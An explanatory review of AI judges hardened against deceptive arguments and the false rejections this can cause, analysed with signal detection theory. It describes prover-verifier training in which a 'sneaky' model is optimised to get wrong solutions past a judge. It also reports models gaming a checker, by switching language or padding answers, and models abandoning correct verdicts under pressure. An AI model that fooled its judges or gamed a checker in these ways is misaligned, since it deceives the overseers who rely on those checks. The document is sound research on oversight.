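# Over-skepticism in evaluators trained against deceptive arguments

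## What is a hardened judge, and when is it too skeptical?

In research on artificial intelligence, a judge (called a "verifier" or "overseer" in some papers) is a model or person that decides whether an answer is correct. Anyone who wants a wrong answer to pass can exploit a judge's mistakes by supporting the answer with a persuasive argument. Developers can harden a judge by training it on deceptive arguments, or on other attacks, until it stops accepting the wrong answers behind them. But a judge that has learned to distrust persuasive arguments may also reject correct answers offered in good faith. Few studies have measured this effect directly, so much of the relevant evidence comes from judges that were not hardened, or that were hardened against something other than arguments.

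### Who uses judges

The simplest use of a judge is grading. Developers comparing language models have thousands of answers to mark, and another language model marks them cheaply. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice in education, where models grade open-ended answers and assignments.

Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a problem several times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The judge can be another language model, or a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of the errors these judges make in *Checking the Checkers*. They warn that training optimises for what the judge rewards, not for what its designer intended.

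In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents, each trained to win, argue over a question in front of a human judge, who picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. To save human time, they suggested that a model trained to predict the human's verdict could judge most of the debates. The scheme depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they left to be tested by experiment. A judge that distrusted honest speakers as much as dishonest ones would remove the advantage this gives to honest agents.

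### How a fluent argument gets through

In an invented example, a shop raises a price of $100 by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. The correct final price is $96, since the cut applies to $120. Someone asked for the final price answers $100 and explains that the two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The judge accepts this explanation, which is short and confident and appeals to a symmetry that sounds mathematical.

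Suppose the developers train the judge on thousands of answers like that one. It could learn to redo the sum, or it could learn an easier rule, that answers which say the changes cancel tend to be wrong. Then an honest customer answers a question about a $100 price that went up by 25% and then down by 20%. She writes that the changes cancel, because five-fourths times four-fifths is one, so the price is $100 again. She is right, but a judge that has learned the easier rule rejects her answer.

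Persuasive language routinely misleads unhardened judges. Hwang and colleagues took maths solutions with deliberate errors and added a line of persuasion, such as a claim that an expert had validated the work or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. They then asked 14 language models to score the solutions from 0 to 5. All 14 were susceptible, though the added line inflated scores by only about 8% at most.

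Explanations that argue for the answer itself seem to mislead judges more. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 unhardened judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain explanation. Judges who had called an answer "definitely incorrect" when they saw it alone accepted it 36 to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with empty filler. People have the same weakness. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) points to cognitive biases that lead human judges to accept plausible-sounding but incorrect arguments.

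In the multimodal experiment, deliberately persuasive text lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.5 points, no more than the plain explanation did. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that these judges distinguish poorly between deceptive and ordinary explanations. If so, training a judge to resist deceptive explanations could easily make it resist ordinary ones too.

### The hardening loop

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest worked example of hardening. The experiments used grade-school maths problems with known answers, a large language model to write solutions, and a judge that, in the main run, had about a thousandth of that model's pretraining compute.

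1. **Generate.** A prompt puts the writer in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should produce correct solutions that the judge accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it should produce wrong solutions that the judge accepts.
2. **Label.** A program compares each final answer with the known one and marks the solution right or wrong. Nobody has to spot the trick in a sneaky solution.
3. **Train the judge.** The judge learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. The researchers balance the training mixture so that half the solutions are correct, and they draw on writers from all earlier rounds.
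4. **Attack again.** The judge now stays fixed while the writer trains against it by reinforcement learning. The attack stops once sneaky wrong solutions score as high as helpful correct ones. The new solutions join the mixture, and the judge trains again.

The judge starts each round from the same initial weights, so any robustness it gains comes entirely from the mixture of solutions it trains on. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a variant that gives the sneaky writer the true answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. They also gave later rounds more weight in the mixture. In the second round, the sneaky writer needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which they take as a sign that the judge had become more robust.

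Hardening a judge against known attacks rarely stops all new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that hardened judges against short strings of text, rather than arguments, that had triggered acceptance. The average number of false acceptances during a training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. To block those too, a developer must harden the judges again, and each round trains them on another batch of convincing answers labeled "wrong".

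The training loop guards against blanket suspicion because half of the solutions are correct, and a judge that rejected everything would do badly on them. But a model writes those correct solutions, and in later rounds that model has been trained to score well with the same judge. The solutions may not resemble the answers that people and models write in everyday use, when they aren't writing for the judge.

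### Two errors, two virtues

A judge can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The judge accepts | The judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | correct acceptance | **false rejection** |
| **The answer is wrong** | **false acceptance** | hit |

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The phrase "false positive" can refer to either error in the literature. Kirchner and colleagues, like Gupta and Joshi, treat acceptance as the positive verdict, so their false positive is an accepted wrong answer. Researchers who think of the judge as an error detector treat rejection as the positive verdict, so their false positive is a rejected correct answer. The results of the multimodal experiment avoid the phrase by giving the rates at which judges reject wrong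 candidates and correct ones.

The two things anyone wants of a judge have names from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that correct answers get accepted, and soundness means that wrong answers get rejected. Write π(x) for the helpful writer's solution to problem x, and v for the judge's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). In Kim and Lee's version:

- Completeness: for every problem x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
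- Soundness: for every problem x and every solution z, if z is wrong, then v(x, z) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues defined completeness so that the writer must always be right. Kim and Lee dropped this requirement because a writer can fail some problems and still present its correct solutions in a form that can be checked. No real judge meets either standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for one that accepts most of the helpful writer's correct solutions and few wrong ones from attacks of limited strength.

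A judge can trivially be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything. A less obvious problem is that Kim and Lee define soundness over every solution anyone might write, but completeness only over the solutions of one cooperative writer. A judge that accepted correct answers in a single approved format and rejected everything else would be both complete and sound, so long as the helpful writer kept to the format. Kim and Lee more or less grant this when they describe the judge as having a proof protocol that the writer must follow. People who write ordinary answers don't know the protocol, so a judge could be perfectly complete and sound and still reject most of their correct work.

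### When a judge is too skeptical

Over-skepticism is a rise in false rejections of ordinary answers that better separation of right from wrong does not repay. The word "rise" calls for a comparison of the same judge before and after hardening. "Repay" allows for a fair trade: a judge that rejects slightly more correct answers but has become far better at telling right from wrong may be worth having, whereas one that has merely grown readier to reject has gained no skill. (Signal detection theory measures the two separately, as sensitivity and criterion.)

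*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports an extreme case of over-skepticism. Chang asked language models whether claims of cause and effect followed from the evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but also 60% of the valid ones. GPT-4-Turbo accepted all 50 valid claims, so they were not especially hard. Nobody had hardened these models as judges, so the result does not show whether hardening causes over-skepticism. Chang suspects safety training but says he cannot trace the cause from behaviour alone.

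*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) comes closer to showing the cause, though its judge was hardened against computer programs rather than arguments. An automated search mutated programs for 250 steps to find ones that a learned judge would overrate. The search succeeded against a fixed judge, which continued to overvalue its programs by 0.037. When the researchers corrected the judge against true results after each round, the error became −0.101, meaning that the judge now undervalued programs in the region where the search operated. True quality still improved, from 0.178 to 0.297. The paper calls this the safe direction in which to fail, though an honest programmer whose work happened to fall in that region would be underrated.

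Some extra rejections have other explanations, one of which is justified strictness. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, then accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an error. Suppose the honest customer had written "$100, they cancel" and left out the multiplication. A judge told to check the figure should accept that, but a judge told to check the argument could fairly reject it for the missing step. An experimenter has to settle which task the judge has before counting its false rejections. It can be hard to tell whether strictness is justified. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of proof grading, one problem asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. Strong solvers pointed this out, and unhardened model judges marked them down for failing to address the problem as stated, which is strict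 but hard to justify.

Training can also damage a judge's overall ability, so that both false rejections and false acceptances rise. With over-skepticism, false rejections rise while false acceptances hold steady or fall. *QEDBENCH* reports false acceptances as well. On a different false statement, nearly every leading model judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to bogus proofs that human graders scored at zero. A judge that marks down true work on one problem and rewards false work on the next is bad at the task rather than skeptical.

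A judge may also reject a correct answer because a critic persuaded it to. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewing model attacked a correct answer of 17 with an irrelevant appeal to the nine-point circle, and the model that had written the answer changed it to 7. The reviewer was probably just mistaken, but a dishonest critic could do the same on purpose. Chang found judges easy to sway. When he told models that he suspected they were wrong, regardless of what they had answered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75.2% of its correct verdicts.

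Such a judge trusts the critic too much, and might even need more hardening, this time against bad objections. An experimenter can distinguish this from over-skepticism by removing the critic and checking whether the rejections remain. Critics don't always make judges reject more correct answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a critic for unhardened judges of code and logic problems. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and false rejections stayed roughly flat.

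### What false rejections cost

When people check what the judge rejects, false rejections waste their time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge that catches 90 of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the correct ones gives reviewers 180 answers to check, half of them correct. If hardening doubles the false-rejection rate and changes nothing else, reviewers must check 270 answers, two-thirds of them correct. When nobody checks, correct answers are lost, or a model responds to the rejection by changing a correct answer to a wrong one, as with the 17 that became 7.

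How much false rejections harm training is more contested. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This understates the harm under the training method that Gupta and Joshi describe as standard, which compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. If a model solves a problem correctly four times and the judge rejects one solution, the average reward is 0.75 and the rejected solution's reward is 0.75 below it, so training makes that correct solution less likely.

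Experiments with unhardened judges give a rough idea of how much wrong verdicts harm training. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the maths responses one rule-based checker had marked wrong were in fact correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, correcting such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. They also cite a study of code generation that injected random errors while holding the sum of the two error rates constant. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when no errors were injected. This gives developers some reason to prefer a judge that rejects too much over one that accepts too much.

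That preference weakens when the rejections follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment with a checker that rejected every answer written in English, right or wrong. One model learned to reply in Chinese, and another kept its reward by filling its responses with repeated words that confused the language detector. A judge that distrusts confident, well-explained answers might similarly teach a model to stop explaining. The paper also notes that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't adapt in this way and learns nothing in that subject.

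## How can a more suspicious judge be told from a better one?

Suppose a judge caught 80% of wrong answers before hardening and catches 95% afterwards. The higher hit rate could mean that the judge has become better at spotting wrong answers, or only that it is more willing to reject answers in general. Signal detection theory separates the two by using both the hit rate and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers the judge rejects.

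The distinction matters because the two changes call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still see the faults but have become more reluctant to call an item faulty, so training them to spot faults would waste money.

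### Sensitivity and criterion

In the theory, each answer looks suspicious to the judge to some degree. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but they overlap with correct ones, because a clumsy correct solution can look more suspicious than a polished wrong one. The judge rejects any answer whose suspiciousness is above a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average correct answer and the average wrong one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, but an experimenter can calculate both from two rates:

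d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Percentages are hard to compare directly because a small shift of the threshold changes a rate near 50% a lot but barely changes a rate near 100%. On the z scale, the same shift moves both rates by the same amount.

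A d' of 0 means the judge can't tell wrong answers from correct ones. A c of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint, and a more negative c means the judge rejects more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that check other models' work, uses this convention. In papers that treat acceptance as the positive response, d' is the same and c changes sign.

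### The same judge with a lower threshold

The judge whose hit rate rose from 80% to 95% might also have had its false-rejection rate rise from 10% to about 32%. (The numbers are invented.) Before hardening, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d' of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Afterwards, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(32%) is about −0.48. The judge would be no better at telling right from wrong, because d' is still 2.12, but it would be more suspicious, because c has fallen to −0.58.

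Suppose instead that the hit rate rose to 95% while false rejections stayed at 10%. Then d' would be 2.93, a real improvement. The criterion would also move to −0.18, even though the judge rejects no more correct answers than before, because c is measured from the midpoint, which shifts when wrong answers become easier to spot. A fall in c therefore doesn't prove over-skepticism unless the false-rejection rate has also risen.

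How much worse the more suspicious judge looks depends on the share of answers that are wrong. When half are wrong, its accuracy falls only from 85% to about 82%. When 5% are wrong, it falls from about 90% to 70%. In that second setting, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the hardened judge catches seven or eight more of them but also rejects about 205 more of the correct ones.

Someone who reads only the rejected answers would notice the same thing. When half the answers are wrong, the share of rejected answers that were correct rises from 11% to 25%. When 5% are wrong, it rises from 70% to 86%. In that case, most of the answers rejected by even the original judge are correct, because there are so many more correct answers to reject.

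The formulas can also be applied to published results. In Chang's test of causal claims, the unhardened Claude 3.5 Haiku's 96% hit rate and 60% false-rejection rate give a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about −1.0. If the theory's assumptions hold, the same model with its threshold at the midpoint would have accepted 77% of the valid claims instead of 40%, and caught 77% of the invalid ones. This suggests that much of its trouble came from where its threshold was set.

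In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's threshold, or criterion, can move without a significant change in its sensitivity, though they studied models deciding whether to act rather than models judging answers. They shifted four models' criteria by training each one to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had nudged towards acting. When they trained on correct labels instead, sensitivity rose and the criterion also moved. Hardening also trains on labels, so a mixture of the two changes is perhaps the most likely outcome, and an experimenter should expect to have to separate them.

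### What a false rejection costs

Whether a lower threshold is worth having depends on what each error costs and how often it occurs. The expected cost per answer is

(share wrong × false-acceptance rate × cost of a false acceptance) + (share correct × false-rejection rate × cost of a false rejection).

If a false rejection wastes one minute of somebody's time and a false acceptance wastes ten, then over 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the original judge's errors waste 195 minutes and the more suspicious judge's about 325. If a false acceptance wastes fifty minutes, the more suspicious judge does better, with about 425 minutes wasted against 595. The two judges break even when a false acceptance wastes about 27 times as much time as a false rejection. When half the answers are wrong, the break-even ratio is only about 1.4.

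A more suspicious judge can be the right one for a dangerous setting. But if hardening hasn't changed d', the developers could have gotten the same result without it by lowering the old judge's threshold, assuming that judge gives scores as well as verdicts.

Mixed cases, where a hardened judge discriminates better but also rejects too readily for its setting, are harder. For example, a hardened judge with a 95% hit rate and a 20% false-rejection rate would have a higher d' than the original, at 2.49. Yet with ten minutes lost per false acceptance and 5% of answers wrong, its errors would take up 215 minutes, compared with the original's 195. Raising its threshold until false rejections were back at 10% would reduce the total to about 150 minutes, and the judge would still catch 89% of the wrong answers.

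There is a formula for the right place. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, give it as a likelihood ratio, β. The judge should reject an answer when its appearance is at least β times as likely in a wrong answer as in a correct one. If correct verdicts cost nothing, their rule becomes

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false acceptance),

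and the best criterion is c = ln(β) ÷ d', where ln is the natural logarithm.

If half the answers are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1 and the best threshold is the midpoint. If 5% are wrong and the errors are still equally bad, β is 19, and the best c for a judge with a d' of 2.12 is about 1.39. That judge would reject fewer than 1% of correct answers and catch only 37% of wrong ones. The hardened judge's c of −0.58 would be ideal at this base rate only if a false acceptance were about 66 times as bad as a false rejection. A threshold tuned on a training mixture in which half the answers are wrong can therefore be far too low for everyday use, even if it was optimal for that mixture.

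Under this rule, the best c also depends on d'. The worse a judge is at telling the two groups apart, the further its threshold should sit from the midpoint, in whichever direction the base rate and the consequences of errors favour. In one of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, the best c is 0.7 for a perceiver with a d' of 2.0 and 1.2 for one with a d' of 1.1. If false acceptances are very harmful and attackers are making wrong answers harder to spot, a judge should become more suspicious. This becomes a problem when the judge applies the same threshold to ordinary answers, where nobody is attacking.

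People seem to gain by following the rule. Lynn and Barrett reanalysed an experiment in which participants earned points for identifying angry faces. One group lost more points for missing an angry face than for a false alarm. In that group, participants who were more inclined to answer "angry" earned more points, even though they were less accurate.

### What common scores show and hide

Most studies of judges report a single score instead of d' and c. The table gives several such scores for the invented judge before hardening, the version that only became more suspicious, and the version that became better.

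| | Before hardening | More suspicious | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| False-rejection rate | 10% | 32% | 10% |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.93 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.58 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy, half wrong | 85% | 82% | 93% |
| Accuracy, 5% wrong | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 82% | 93% |
| Matthews correlation, half wrong | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Matthews correlation, 5% wrong | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
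| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Developers can use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect if the test has the same base rate of wrong answers as real use. On a test where half the answers are wrong, the three-point loss could be mistaken for noise, but the same judge would lose about 20 points where wrong answers are rare. A useless judge can also have high accuracy. If 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that accepts everything scores 95%, higher than any of the three in the table.

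Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate with the share of correct answers accepted, so it does not depend on the base rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose judges by this score, and their case is good for their purpose, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by the judge's hit rate minus its false-rejection rate, and balanced accuracy rises and falls with that multiplier. For the invented judge, hardening lowers the multiplier from 0.70 to 0.63, which is tolerable. Hardening distorts the absolute figures much more. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, the original judge would reject 13.5% of its answers, and the hardened judge would reject about 35%.

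But balanced accuracy still depends on both sensitivity and criterion. It fell in the worked example although d' stayed the same. Dong and colleagues report a real example from a benchmark that tests whether models use a tool at the right times. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

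Collot and colleagues' data show how much the threshold can affect a comparison of judges. They tested two unhardened judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B has the higher accuracy, but A has the higher balanced accuracy. By the formulas above, A's d' is about 1.7 and B's about 1.6, so they differ mostly in criterion, at roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but it raises 64 more false alarms than B to catch 16 more violations, and someone who has to review those alarms might prefer B.

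The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each answer: whether it was wrong and whether the judge rejected it. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the coefficient gives no credit for accepting every answer. It also penalises the extra false rejections in the table, and more heavily when wrong answers are rare. However, a low value doesn't show what caused it. The original judge's score drops from 0.70 to 0.45 only because the base rate changed, and the hardened judge's drops further because its threshold moved, although sensitivity is unchanged in both cases.

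The area under the curve (AUC) has the opposite weakness. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-rejection rate at every threshold, so drawing it requires scores or confidence ratings, not just verdicts. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious to the judge than a randomly chosen correct one. If the theory's assumptions hold, AUC depends only on d'. In the table, AUC stays at 0.93 while false rejections more than triple. A developer who reported only AUC would rightly conclude that hardening had not harmed the judge's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, but would miss the harm to its behaviour.

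The hit and false-rejection rates are more informative than any of these scores, and a reader can calculate d' and c from them. A reader can't do this if a paper gives only accuracy on a balanced test. Lynn and Barrett show that a judge with a d' of 2 can have an accuracy near 80% with c at either −0.5 or 0.5, so a suspicious judge and a trusting one can get the same score.

### When the two groups vary by different amounts

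The formulas for d' and c assume that suspicion follows a bell curve among correct answers and among wrong ones, and that the two curves are equally wide. If the widths differ, moving the threshold changes d' even when the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones stays the same.

The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose the judge again starts with 80% hits and 10% false rejections, but the curve for correct answers is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for wrong ones. Lowering the threshold until hits reach 95% raises false rejections to about 23% and d' from 2.12 to 2.39. An experimenter would report that the judge had become both better and more suspicious, although only its threshold had moved. If the curve for wrong answers is instead 1.5 times as wide, lowering the threshold to reach 95% hits raises false rejections to 47% and reduces d' to 1.72, so the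 judge seems to have become worse.

There is some evidence that the widths differ in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) put 8,000 factual questions to three small open models at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. He measured evidence by the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer, and plotted z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at many levels of confidence. Equal widths would give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, which means that the evidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones.

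Cacioli treated correct answers as the signal. If rejection is the positive response instead, the slopes invert to roughly 1.2 to 1.9, and slopes above 1 make greater suspicion look like greater skill. But his models were reporting confidence in their own answers, not judging someone else's, and they had not been hardened against deceptive arguments. His result is therefore a reason to check judges for unequal widths, but not a basis for predicting what the check would find.

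Cacioli also estimated the ratio of widths by fitting the whole model to the data. For the one model without instruction tuning, this gave ratios of 1.17 and 1.38, where the slopes had been 0.78 and 0.84, so the two methods give opposite answers about which group varied more. Two measures of sensitivity also ranked two instruction-tuned models differently. On trivia questions at the default temperature, a version of d' that allows for unequal widths put Mistral-7B-Instruct ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 1.97 against 1.39, while AUC put it behind, at 0.71 against 0.77. Cacioli warns that the way he grouped the data inflated Mistral's figure, and that the evidence doesn't quite follow bell curves. Similar difficulties are likely when the theory is applied to judges.

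For his main experiment, he predicted that temperature would change only the threshold. Raising it did shift the criterion, but it also increased AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, while the models' answers became less accurate. Higher temperatures spread out the log-probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly without adding to the models' knowledge. So a change that seems likely to affect only the threshold may also raise measured sensitivity, and that rise need not mean that a model has become more competent.

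Bare verdicts can't reveal whether the widths are equal. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, that takes ratings. If a judge says how confident it is in each verdict, an experimenter can calculate d' separately at each level of confidence. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applies this check to human listeners: if d' stays about the same from level to level, the assumption is reasonable. If it drifts, *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, which deals with people judging whether arguments are valid, gives a replacement that uses the slope, s:

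d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-rejection rate)]

In the example with the wider curve for correct answers, s stays at 1.5 and d_a at 2.17 when the threshold moves, as they should.

A smaller problem is that z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. GPT-4-Turbo, for instance, rejected none of Chang's 50 valid claims. The usual fix is to add half a rejection to the count and one answer to the total, so 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.

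### Comparing criteria across tests

Even with equal widths, c has no fixed zero. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion calculated from right-or-wrong labels depends on a benchmark's mix of examples. Take the original judge, with its 10% false rejections, and give it subtler wrong answers that lie only one standard deviation from the correct ones. Its hit rate drops to 39% and c rises from 0.22 to 0.78, as though it had become more trusting. In fact it treats every correct answer exactly as before. A criterion measured on deceptive arguments therefore says little about the criterion on ordinary answers. The comparison that matters is between the same judge before and after hardening, on the same ordinary answers. (Building such a test, and checking the judge's calibration on it, raises problems of its own.)

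A judge can also seem suspicious only because it prefers the word "No". Such a judge will look suspicious when asked whether an answer is correct, but trusting when asked whether the answer is mistaken. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models each question in two opposite wordings. For four of the models, the apparent reluctance to act was almost entirely a preference for "No", while the other twelve remained reluctant once that preference had been removed. Asking a hardened judge both questions would show whether it distrusts answers or has only learned to favor the word its training rewarded.

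## Which way do judges err before they are hardened?

Making a judge stricter helps at first if it accepts too many wrong answers, because the wrong answers it newly catches outweigh the correct ones it newly rejects. If it already rejects too much, hardening that makes it even stricter does harm from the start. As far as published accounts show, none of the judges discussed below had been hardened against deceptive arguments. Most of them accepted too much, but there are large exceptions, and at least one model has erred in both directions.

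### Judges that agree too easily

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments. Language models also wrote the feedback, and human experts marked the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

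Accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge at the edge of the typical range, which caught 25% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback, would have been right about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stricter than the other judges. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Those rates give a d' of about 1.07 and a c of 0.45. A judge at the edge of the typical range would have almost the same d', 1.08, but a c of 1.21. This comparison is rough because the typical figures are limits, not one judge's results, but it suggests that Gemini was no better than the others at telling valid feedback from invalid and only had a lower threshold for calling feedback invalid.

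In 1,000 pieces of feedback, Gemini would catch about 21 more invalid ones than the typical judge but also reject about 113 more valid ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if accepting invalid feedback is more than about five times as bad as rejecting valid feedback. So "too agreeable" is a fair description of these judges if bad feedback does real harm to students, but not if every mistake counts the same.

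The study's main task was to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. The judges overestimated on average, but strictness also caused the largest single error, an estimate of 75.2% for a model whose true figure was 92.8%. Combining the judges did little to correct their shared leniency. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Gupta and Joshi found that language models that mark answers for reinforcement learning also tend to err by accepting. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A program that used fixed rules to compare answers with a key accepted no wrong answers on the same problems but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a judge checks and who built it. Rules that match answers to a key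 and software tests written by a language model mostly err by rejecting, whereas language models that read and assess an answer mostly err by accepting.

Some language models accept answers that contain no argument at all. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o. A developer could make the first two models much stricter towards such responses without changing how they judge correct answers.

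The main exception in their review is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score responses). It accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its d' is about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the language model on MATH-500, and its c is about −0.9, compared with 0.3. So it seems to separate right from wrong better than the language model but still rejects far more correct responses. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot, lowering the 2.0% and raising the d'. This can't explain the 39.2%, which comes from the correct responses alone. The model therefore already needs a higher threshold for rejecting responses, before any hardening.

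### Explanations that make judges more lenient

Judges become even more lenient when an answer comes with an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* showed 14 judges images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer. Of these answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the correct ones. A plain explanation reduced these rates to 29.7% and 12.6%.

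Both rates fell because the judges' threshold shifted toward acceptance. A higher c here means readier acceptance, and c rose by 0.39 with a plain explanation, 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.39 with deliberately persuasive text. On average d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%, because the additional correct answers the judges accepted offset most of the additional wrong ones.

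Seeing an explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 percentage points in the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Ignorance of the subject doesn't account for the leniency, because persuasive text also reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers from about 84% to 77% on a separate set of easy questions, which they could answer themselves 93.2% of the time.

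These judges are too lenient, but becoming stricter would help them little because they are poor at telling wrong answers from right ones. Their average rates with a plain explanation correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.61 and a criterion (c) of 0.84. Moving the threshold to the midpoint, which is the best place when half the answers are wrong and both errors are equally bad, would raise the hit rate from 30% to about 62%, but it would also triple false rejections, from 13% to about 38%. Accuracy would rise only from about 59% to 62%.

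The same paper tried to make judges stricter by adding a sentence to the instructions of ten of them, which then assessed answers accompanied by persuasive explanations. The most effective sentence was "Be conservative in accepting the candidate answer as correct." According to the paper, it increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and the acceptance of correct ones by 11%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that caution made the judges better at both.

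But the two percentages have different baselines. The first compares judges who saw persuasive explanations with and without the instruction. The second compares judges who had both the explanation and the instruction with judges who had neither. Most of the rise in accepted correct answers therefore belongs to the explanations, which make judges accept more of everything. The average rates show what the instruction itself did. (The values of d' and c in the table are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.)

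| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| … and told to be conservative | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| … and told to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| … and told that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.94 |

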